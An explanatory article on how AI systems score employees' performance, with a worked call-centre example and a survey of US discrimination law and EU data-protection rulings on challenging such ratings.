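# Governing AI systems that rate employees and professionals

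## How AI systems rate workers and what depends on the rating

A performance appraisal is an employer's periodic judgement of how well a person does their job. Usually a manager reviews the year, writes a few paragraphs, picks a grade and discusses both with the employee. The employer uses the result to set pay rises and bonuses, choose people for promotion and plan training. The appraisal also becomes part of the written record the employer will rely on if it later disciplines or dismisses the employee.

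An AI rating system uses statistics, machine learning or a language model to score, rank or describe a person's work. The employer often buys it from the company that builds or supplies it (the vendor). Researchers treat such systems as one branch of algorithmic management, the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers used to do, such as scheduling shifts and assigning tasks. According to Alessio Bertolini, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute cited in Euronews (2025), algorithmic management has existed in some form since the 1990s, and the recent wave of AI has revived it.

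### Types of rating

The simplest systems measure output and speed, such as parcels packed per hour, claims closed per day or minutes logged as active. Scanners and login records supply the numbers, and the software compares each worker with a target or with colleagues. *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), an article from Finunions, the Finnish trade unions' office in Brussels, names Amazon's warehouses as one of the best-known cases. Counting needs little or no AI. The count may be perfectly accurate, but problems tend to arise from what it omits. *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, uses the example of a pregnant worker who may face discipline for missing an algorithmic productivity standard, even though she has an accommodation to take extra breaks.

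Call centre supervisors have long listened to a handful of each agent's calls and filled in a form. Automatic scoring extends this review to every call. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a second program checks the text against a list of requirements, such as greeting the customer, confirming their identity and offering the right product. Some systems also estimate mood from pitch, pace and interruptions.

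In customer rating systems, a passenger, hotel guest or caller gives a worker one to five stars, and software combines the ratings into a single score for each worker. *Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia et al., 2022) describes freelance platforms that compute this kind of aggregate score and associate it with the person's performance. The score can fall because of anything the customer disliked, including the price, the wait or the worker's accent.

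In some jobs, output cannot be clearly credited to one person, so an employer may use a statistical estimate instead. The leading example is the value-added model for teachers, which estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores after adjusting for the pupils' earlier results. Because the rating depends on comparing many pupils and classrooms, a teacher cannot check it against a lesson plan or a colleague's notes from observing a class.

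The newest type uses a large language model, a program trained on text that writes prose on request. A manager pastes in notes and gets back a draft appraisal, or the employer submits a piece of work and asks for a score. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*, observed that many managers now use AI to polish what they write about employees. The business-software company Salesforce advertises a "Manager Agent" in Slack, its messaging product, that helps with performance evaluations and promotions. In universities, ratings of research can support promotion decisions. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, compared a University of Sheffield department's own quality ratings of 58 of its journal articles with scores from ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two sets of scores had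 a moderate positive correlation whether the models received the full article or only its title and abstract, which suggests that much of the agreement may come from topic and presentation rather than from a close reading of the research. The sample was small and came from a single department, and all three models are well behind current ones.

### From a phone call to a warning

Take an invented worker, Irene, who answers calls for an electricity supplier. The phone system stores the audio of each call, its length, and the stars that the customer gives afterwards. Software transcribes the audio and marks each call out of 100 against a checklist. At the end of the month it combines three averages, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Call quality counts for half, speed for 30% and customer ratings for 20%. Irene has 82 for quality, 61 for speed and 75 from customers:

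0.5 × 82 + 0.3 × 61 + 0.2 × 75 = 74.3

Irene's score is 0.7 points below 75, her employer's cutoff between "needs improvement" and "meets expectations." Only agents at or above the cutoff receive a monthly bonus, and those who fall below it two months in a row get a written warning.

Errors can enter at every step. If a colleague takes calls under Irene's login, the system attributes those calls to her. If the transcription software makes mistakes with her accent, it may miss the identity check, worth 20 points, on one call in ten. That would lower her quality average from 84 to 82. With 84, her total would be 75.3 and she would get the bonus. Her speed figure may be accurate but misleading, because the routing software sends her the callers who dispute their bills, and those calls run long. Customers may be rating the tariff rather than the agent. Someone at the vendor or the employer chose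 the weights, and someone chose the cut-off, so a difference of less than one point decides whether she gets a bonus or moves a step closer to a warning. Finally, a supervisor sees the words "needs improvement" on a screen and may issue the warning without opening any of the calls.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures, which in Irene's case is good telephone service. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone measures the same performance again. If Irene works the same way all year but her total varies between 68 and 80, the score is unreliable. The accent problem reduces validity instead, because the software mishears her in the same way every month and her score is consistently wrong. Language models have also made validity harder to achieve by changing the work itself. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reported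 in December that managers in Singapore struggle to tell how much of the work they appraise came from the employee and how much from an AI tool.

The remaining terms concern what Irene and others can do about the score. Disclosure means telling workers, their representatives or the public that a rating system is in use, what data it uses and what effect its ratings have. Contestability is a worker's practical ability to check a rating, dispute it and have it corrected. Irene may know that quality counts for half of her score and still be unable to contest it. To do that, she needs to get the transcripts, compare them with the audio to find the missed identity checks, and take the result to someone who has to respond.

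Human review means that a person examines an automated rating or decision and has the information and authority to change it. For example, a supervisor who can restore the points does this by listening to the disputed calls. Signing the warning because the screen shows 74.3 is not review, and if nobody else has any real influence on the outcome, the signed warning is still a solely automated decision.

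An audit tests the whole system, rather than a single result, for accuracy, fairness or legal compliance. The employer, the vendor or an outsider can carry it out. An auditor might have people transcribe 500 calls by hand, then compare their transcripts with the software's to see whether the software makes more mistakes with some accents than with others. Irene could not find that pattern from her own file. But a good audit result would not restore her bonus, because a system can be accurate on average and still be wrong about her.

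### How common the systems are

The widest survey of employers comes from the OECD. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. According to a later OECD summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure was 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

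These numbers cover far more than rating. The 15 uses include drawing up work schedules and recording working time, and a tool counts even if it contains no AI. Tools that evaluate workers are those that set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or maintain a leaderboard. Their adoption averaged 11% in Japan and 35% in the four European countries, ranging from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. In the United States, adoption averaged 90% across all three groups of tools, and more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. Monitoring the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails", the use closest to call scoring, was among those that European firms were less likely to adopt.

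Workers report lower figures than managers do. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a study by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports that 19% of EU employees surveyed in 2024 said a computer program monitors their performance. Such monitoring was most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport, and comparatively rare in education. The OECD and Eurofound results are compatible because a firm counts as an adopter if one department has one tool, while an employee answers only for herself and may not know whether a program monitors her.

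Neither survey provides much information about managers who use a chatbot on their own initiative. The evidence on them is weaker and comes mostly from companies with something to sell. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, from October 2026, reported a survey of 1,000 managers by the firm Headway, in which 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. The figure in a similar survey a year earlier was 41%, but a change in sample or wording could explain the difference.

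Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports much higher numbers. The company, a résumé-writing service, commissioned the survey of 1,342 American managers from an online polling platform in June 2025. About 65% of the managers used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of the managers who used it for these decisions, 78% used it to determine raises, 77% promotions and 64% terminations. In the same group, 21% let it make decisions without human input often or all the time, or about 13% of everyone surveyed. "Using AI to determine a raise" can mean anything from following a recommendation to asking a chatbot for the going rate.

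Human-resources departments report less use of AI than managers do. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, found in December 2025 that 39% of its respondents' organisations used AI in human resources. (Its report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. The fourth most common was at 14%, and performance management was not in the top four. HR Dive cites another SHRM finding that 68% of organisations expected to use AI to monitor and evaluate performance. Managers may report more use partly because they use AI in ways that human resources never approved. CIO Dive reported on a survey of 399 managers by The Predictive Index, which sells workplace assessments. It found that 44% had entered employees' names and performance details into public AI tools, while only 45% of the organisations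 surveyed had a formal written policy on AI in performance management. A rule that covers only the systems an employer has formally bought would miss these managers' use of public tools.

### What a low rating costs before anyone is dismissed

Irene loses a bonus this month because of her score, though she may never lose her job over it. If the employer also lets the best-rated agents choose their shifts first, she works more Saturdays, and when a team-leader post comes up, the shortlist starts with people who "exceed expectations". If her annual score costs her a 2% rise on a salary of €28,000, she is €560 worse off in the first year and at least as much in every later year, because each new rise is calculated from a lower salary. A dismissal usually comes with a date, a letter and a stated reason that a court can examine, but a worse shift or a missed place on a shortlist comes with none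 of these, and she may not connect it with the rating.

Across the six countries in the OECD survey, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance. A worker who misses out on a reward still loses money. Among managers who use the software, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision is wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the system's decisions or recommendations, so Irene's complaint may reach someone who cannot explain her score.

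Being rated can also harm workers, whatever rating they receive. Of the three functions Eurofound examined, performance monitoring was the most consistently associated with poorer health and well-being. In already strained jobs, it was associated with more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether monitoring causes the strain or employers monitor strained jobs more. Among workers who reported AI-related data collection, 58% in finance and 51% in manufacturing also feared that it would lead to decisions biased against them, according to the OECD's *AI and work*.

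There are five main views on how law should govern AI ratings of workers. Some hold that general employment law on discrimination, dismissal and contract already covers ratings, whether a person or an AI system produces them. Others want each worker to have a right to know about a rating and challenge it, which European data-protection law provides in part. A third group would require vendors and employers to test and document a system before it is used to rate anyone, which is the approach of the EU AI Act. Trade unions argue that employers should have to negotiate over a system with workers' representatives, because one worker has too little information and power to dispute it alone. Others would ban some uses, such as scoring workers' emotions or dismissing workers based on customers' star ratings, because they consider them too unsound or too intrusive for any procedure to fix.

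## The view that general employment law is enough

Supporters of this view want courts to judge what an employer did to a worker, whatever tool it used. An employer that denies someone a promotion because of her race breaks the law whether the biased rating came from a manager or from software. American discrimination statutes and contract law refer to decisions and practices rather than technologies, so they have covered AI ratings since employers began using them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* makes the same point about hiring decisions, which have always had legal consequences whether a person or a machine made them.

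Supporters also argue that rules written for a specific technology become outdated. A narrow definition of the technology soon misses new products, while a broad one covers ordinary spreadsheets. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Workday, Salesforce and OpenAI, objected on similar grounds to SB 947, a California bill on automated discipline and dismissal. It argued that the bill would cover conventional analytics software, and that a single dismissal could fall under four overlapping sets of rules, two of them still bills. Colorado's experience gives the argument some support. According to Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, the state passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. However, political opposition may explain that history as much as outdated drafting does.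 The Business Software Alliance's case also depends partly on two sets of regulations that California wrote specifically for automated decisions, so it is an argument against adding more rules, not for relying on general law alone.

### Claims under federal discrimination law

Suppose that Irene, the call centre agent with a score of 74.3, works in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in pay, promotion and dismissal as well as hiring. To prove intentional discrimination, Irene would have to show that her employer treated her worse because of, say, her national origin. A supervisor who restores lost points for American-born agents but refuses to do so for immigrants is discriminating intentionally, even if the software makes the same mistakes with everyone.

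Often the software recognizes some accents less accurately than others without anyone intending harm. This situation is covered by disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on a protected group, without proof of intent. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

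The disparate impact doctrine began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The plaintiffs in Griggs already worked for the company, which required a diploma or passing scores on general tests to transfer to better-paid departments. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Court extended the doctrine to promotions that supervisors decide by their own judgement. A claim about appraisal scores would therefore need no new legal theory.

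To win, a worker must identify a particular practice, such as a rating cut-off for promotion, and show that it causes the unequal result. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. Irene's employer might do this by showing that agents with higher scores resolve more callers' problems. Even then, the worker can win if she identifies an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less unequal effects and the employer refuses to adopt it. Transcription software that makes fewer mistakes with accents could be such an alternative.

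### The four-fifths rule

The usual first check for unequal results is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which cover promotion as well as hiring. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

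Imagine that a company considers 300 agents for promotion and promotes everyone whose AI rating is above a cut-off. It promotes 60 of 200 white agents and 21 of 100 Black agents:

White agents: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

Black agents: 21 ÷ 100 = 21%

Ratio: 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

The company fails the test, but it would have passed if it had promoted three more Black agents. With groups this small, chance is a plausible explanation. If the ratings had no connection with race, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would still appear about one time in ten. With ten times as many agents and the same promotion rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap.

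The rule can also miss a real difference. If a large company promotes 1,200 of 4,000 white agents (30%) and 520 of 2,000 Black agents (26%), the ratio is 0.87 and the company passes, though chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 800. The rule works especially badly for rare penalties. If low ratings lead a company to dismiss 2% of its white agents and 4% of its Black agents, Black agents lose their jobs at twice the rate. But if the company compares the shares of agents it keeps, the ratio is 96 ÷ 98, or 0.98, and the company still passes.

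A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the software caused the gap or that the employer broke the law. The company may have routed harder calls to some agents, and the employer may still be able to show business necessity. A rating can also be unlawful or invalid when the ratio is above 0.8, and the ratio does not show whether Irene's own score was correct.

### Disability and age

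The Americans with Disabilities Act requires an employer to make reasonable accommodation for a qualified employee's disability, unless that would cause undue hardship. If Irene stammers, her employer might have to leave speed out of her score or ask a person to mark her calls. This duty usually begins when the employee asks for a change, and Irene is unlikely to ask for a change to a score she does not know about. The act also restricts standards that screen out people with disabilities. A worker could use that restriction to challenge a productivity average that counts medical leave as time with no output.

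The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. It allows disparate-impact claims, but it gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. If older workers miss a speed target more often, the employer can defend the target by showing that it was reasonable to measure speed.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

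The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these statutes. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order led the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that lowers the priority of such claims "to the maximum degree possible", as Colosimo reported in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* (2026).

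Five days later, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer could justify a test by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (Religion Clause, 2026) quotes a passage that describes disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, with liability only when unequal effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination. On that reading, Irene would probably have no claim over software that misrecognizes her speech because of her accent, since nobody intended the errors.

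Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal published by a group of former EEOC leaders. They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, without requiring a motive. They also criticised the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In their view, disparate impact is "one of the few legal guardrails" that lead employers to check automated systems for unjustified barriers. The former officials have the stronger argument on the statute's text, because the 1991 amendment requires the employer to prove business necessity. The Supreme Court has not yet decided the constitutional question.

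The government is also withdrawing the guidance and data that support disparate-impact cases. The federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). In its regulatory agenda, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. It has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which larger employers count their staff by job category, sex and race. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) predicts that the agency will struggle to challenge neutral-looking algorithms if it cannot rely mainly on statistical disparities.

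Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Zheliabovskii noted in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and state agencies can enforce their own discrimination laws. The National Law Review article adds that the Uniform Guidelines gave employers an accepted way to prove that a test was job-related. Without the guidelines, employers may find it harder to defend a rating. But workers lose the help of an agency that could investigate a rating system at public expense.

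### State law in Texas and California

Texas and California have taken opposite positions on unintended discrimination. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI with intent to discriminate. Epstein Becker Green notes that unequal effects alone do not create liability under the act. The ratio of 0.70 in the promotion example would therefore not establish a violation on its own. Texas workers can still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII.

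California amended the regulations under its Fair Employment and Housing Act, effective 1 October 2025. The amendments apply existing discrimination law to any computational process that makes or "facilitates" a decision about an employment benefit, which includes promotion, pay, selection for training and protection from discharge. Irene's employer could not avoid the regulations by having a supervisor sign the warning, because the score would still have facilitated the decision. Employers must keep data from the system and related employment records for four years, so a worker who sues two years after losing a promotion should be able to get the scores from that time.

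The regulations also make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, so an employer can cite careful tests in its defence and a worker can cite the lack of them. This does not require employers to test, or exempt those that do from liability. An employer that compared its software's transcription errors across accents and corrected the differences it found would have a better defence than one that relied on a vendor's general assurance that the product is fair. California's regulations thus mention the technology by name, but the legal question is still the general one of whether the employer discriminated.

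### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The employers that used the tools are not defendants. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday is directly liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had delegated part of the work of choosing candidates to it. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action on the age claim. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age statute's disparate-impact provisions do not protect job applicants.

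On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest complaint (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She held that California's discrimination law may apply to jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats employment gaps, which medical leave can cause, as a proxy for disability. The ruling lets these claims go forward but does not decide whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

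On 28 May 2026 a magistrate judge in the case also held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias-testing data that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction. The plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed, and can run their own tests if they can afford an expert. But the ruling may weaken the incentive that California's regulations create. Lawyers already advise employers to analyse their workforce data under privilege, as the National Law Review article does. An employer generally cannot rely on a test in court while keeping it secret, so it has reason to disclose favourable tests and withhold the rest.

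Mobley concerns hiring, and its legal theories apply unevenly to appraisal. The ruling on applicants makes little difference to Irene, since the age statute already protects existing employees from disparate impact. The claim about medical leave applies more easily, because an output average can penalise an absence just as a screening tool can penalise a gap in a résumé. Vendor liability is less certain. Epstein Becker Green reads the decisions as covering tools that score or rank people, not tools that only apply an employer's fixed criteria. If Irene's employer chose the weights and the cut-off, the vendor could argue that the employer made the decision. But Irene has less need to sue the vendor, because she has one employer, which holds the scores of all her colleagues, while the plaintiff in Mobley applied to many companies that used the same software.

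### Kistler v. Eightfold

Kistler v. Eightfold AI relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove discrimination. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a vendor of hiring software, in January 2026. They allege that it secretly collected data about applicants, including social media profiles and internet activity, and gave employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's "likelihood of success". Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes the plaintiffs' description of these scores as "hidden credit reports". Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers supplied.

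If the scores are consumer reports, applicants have rights that discrimination law does not give them. JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* explains that an employer must tell a person in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get written permission. The employer must also notify the person before and after it uses the report against them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, vendors could have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and to investigate disputed information. An applicant could use these rights to correct a score that was wrong for reasons unrelated to race, sex or age.

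The statute applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that these could include a company that collects personal data to train an algorithm for scoring workers. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025, but Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) stresses that the statute itself did not change. The theory may still be difficult to establish. In 2015 a magistrate judge dismissed a similar claim about LinkedIn's reference searches, although he allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint (Mintz 2015). On 4 August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on Eightfold's motion to dismiss in Kistler, and she had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its summary.

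Kistler is also a hiring case, but the statute's definition of employment purposes includes "promotion, reassignment or retention", according to Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024). The greater obstacle for appraisal is where the data comes from. An employer that scores its own workers with its own records is not buying a report from anyone. A vendor that scores Irene's calls does supply a score, but it may argue that it only processes her employer's recordings. The claim would be stronger against a company that collected drivers' ratings from several delivery platforms and sold a combined score to the next employer. Even a complete victory for Kistler might therefore leave most internal appraisals outside the statute.

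### Workers who never learn about the score

The main objection to relying on general law is that most American employees work at will. Their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not prohibit, and usually does not have to give a reason. A rating is not unlawful merely because it is inaccurate. If the software lowers Irene's score because a colleague used her login, she has no discrimination claim. She might have a contract claim if her employer had promised a bonus to every agent with a score of at least 75, but not if the bonus was at the employer's discretion. Many public employees have constitutional due process rights, which private employees do not have against their employers. General law protects workers better in countries that require a valid reason for dismissal, although a dismissal rule does not help someone who has only lost a bonus.

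A worker may also have a valid claim and never discover it. Irene knows that she missed a promotion, but not that a score removed her from the shortlist or that other agents with her accent had the same problem. Title VII normally gives her 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC, depending on the state. That time may run out before she learns enough to suspect discrimination.

Defenders of general law reply that a lawsuit can uncover what the employer did not disclose. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a plaintiff can demand scores, settings and internal messages. Software may also make a group claim easier to bring. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action by about 1.5 million women, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion. A company that applies one scoring formula to every employee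 gives them a common practice to challenge. The prospect of such a case could lead employers to test their systems even if few workers sue.

But plaintiffs usually reach discovery only after they allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Mobley took 17 months to get past that stage, and he at least knew that companies had rejected him and whose software they used. Deterrence also depends on employers expecting someone to sue. Bloomberg Government reported that the Justice Department's opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, which suggests that legal risk was part of the reason for testing. With less federal enforcement, more of that risk has to come from workers' lawsuits, and an employer can reduce it by not telling workers they have a score.

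## The view that each worker needs a right to know and to challenge: European law

General employment law gives little help to a worker who never learns that she has a score. Supporters of individual rights therefore want each worker to be able to see her rating, understand it and have a person reconsider it. European data-protection law already covers ratings because they are information about a particular person, and it applies whether or not anyone has discriminated. Workers also have little bargaining power, because they depend on the employer for their income and can hardly refuse to be scored. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), by the Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, argues that this imbalance makes an opaque system even harder to understand. Employees may not know what data the employer feeds into it, let alone why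 it produced a particular result.

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and gives "performance at work" as the first example. If Irene, the call centre agent with a score of 74.3, works in an EU country, her employer is profiling her every time the software scores a call.

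### Access and correction

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Irene to a copy of the personal data her employer holds about her. The employer normally has one month to answer and cannot charge for the first copy. She could ask for her monthly totals, the marks for each call, the transcripts and the customers' star ratings.

The right also covers opinions. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an examination and wanted to see his script. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data because they expressed a view of his performance. By the same reasoning, an appraisal is the employee's personal data whether a manager or a language model wrote it.

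Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected, which works well for facts but poorly for judgements. Irene can demand a correction if the transcript omits an identity check that she can be heard making on the recording, or if a colleague took calls under her login. The court noted in Nowak's case that a candidate cannot use this right to change wrong answers after the examination, although he could object if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. Irene likewise cannot use it to argue that speed should count for less than 30% of her score.

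### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Regulators rarely accept employees' consent as valid, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let workers obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

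An employer could avoid these conditions by having a supervisor sign every warning, but the CJEU made that harder in a case about credit scores.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after it received a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

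The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can infringe it even if the person affected never invokes it.

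Suppose Irene's software flags 100 agents for a written warning and supervisors sign 98 of them without listening to a call. Her score then looks much like SCHUFA's. If supervisors listened to the calls and cancelled 30 of the warnings, the employer could argue more convincingly that people were deciding. The court did not set a percentage. OnLabor applies the ruling to promotion and concludes that an employer may have no right to let software sort candidates if the employer merely "rubber stamps" the result.

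That extension is plausible but not settled. The CJEU was concerned about a gap that arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. An employer that runs the software on its own staff both produces the score and makes the decision, so it cannot blame another company for either. A court might still find that the decision was solely automated, but that would probably depend on what the supervisor contributed.

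### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

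An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check her own. The CJEU instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

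Irene's employer could do that in two sentences, by telling her that she was 0.7 points short of the bonus and that she would have reached the required 75 with 1.4 more points for quality, about 2.3 more for speed or 3.5 more from customers. She would learn what to work on, but not that the software missed her identity checks. She still needs the general right of access to find that out, so the two rights are most useful together.

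A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret. A vendor therefore cannot refuse access just by calling its weights proprietary. But Irene may have to wait for a regulator to decide, and she may never see the weights.

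### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers.

In one case, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that Uber had supplied only a general description of the data, as a PDF. The court held that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. It also ruled that a PDF is not machine-readable, and gave Uber one month to comply or face a financial penalty.

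Another case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud without hearing their side. Uber said a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator, the company did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind the closures so they could check its accuracy. It also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret, Eurofound notes. In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had failed to comply.

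Ola assigned its drivers fraud probability scores and "earnings profiles". Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* explains that the scores and profiles helped determine which jobs drivers got and at what rates. The court again rejected the argument that disclosure would undermine security and expose trade secrets.

The Uber ruling on closed accounts is the most useful of the three for appraisals, because it put the burden on the company to show that its reviewers influenced the decisions. Irene's employer would need records of supervisors listening to calls and changing scores. However, all three cases were mainly about information. They helped drivers contest decisions but did not establish whether any driver had committed fraud.

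### The €825 million fine

A regulator can punish a company for the decision itself. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, summarised the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the authority, drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process.

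Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if the courts accept that figure, the authority's reasoning would apply to an ordinary employer that let customers' star ratings trigger a suspension without human involvement.

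The case also shows how slow the process is. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, dates the original complaint to 2020. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and a Swiss group that helped them is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation.

### Foodinho and Deliveroo in Italy

Both Uber disputes involved workers who lost their accounts, while the Italian authority dealt with scores that had a less visible effect. In 2021 it fined the Glovo-owned delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. According to OnLabor's summary, the companies' systems scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results.

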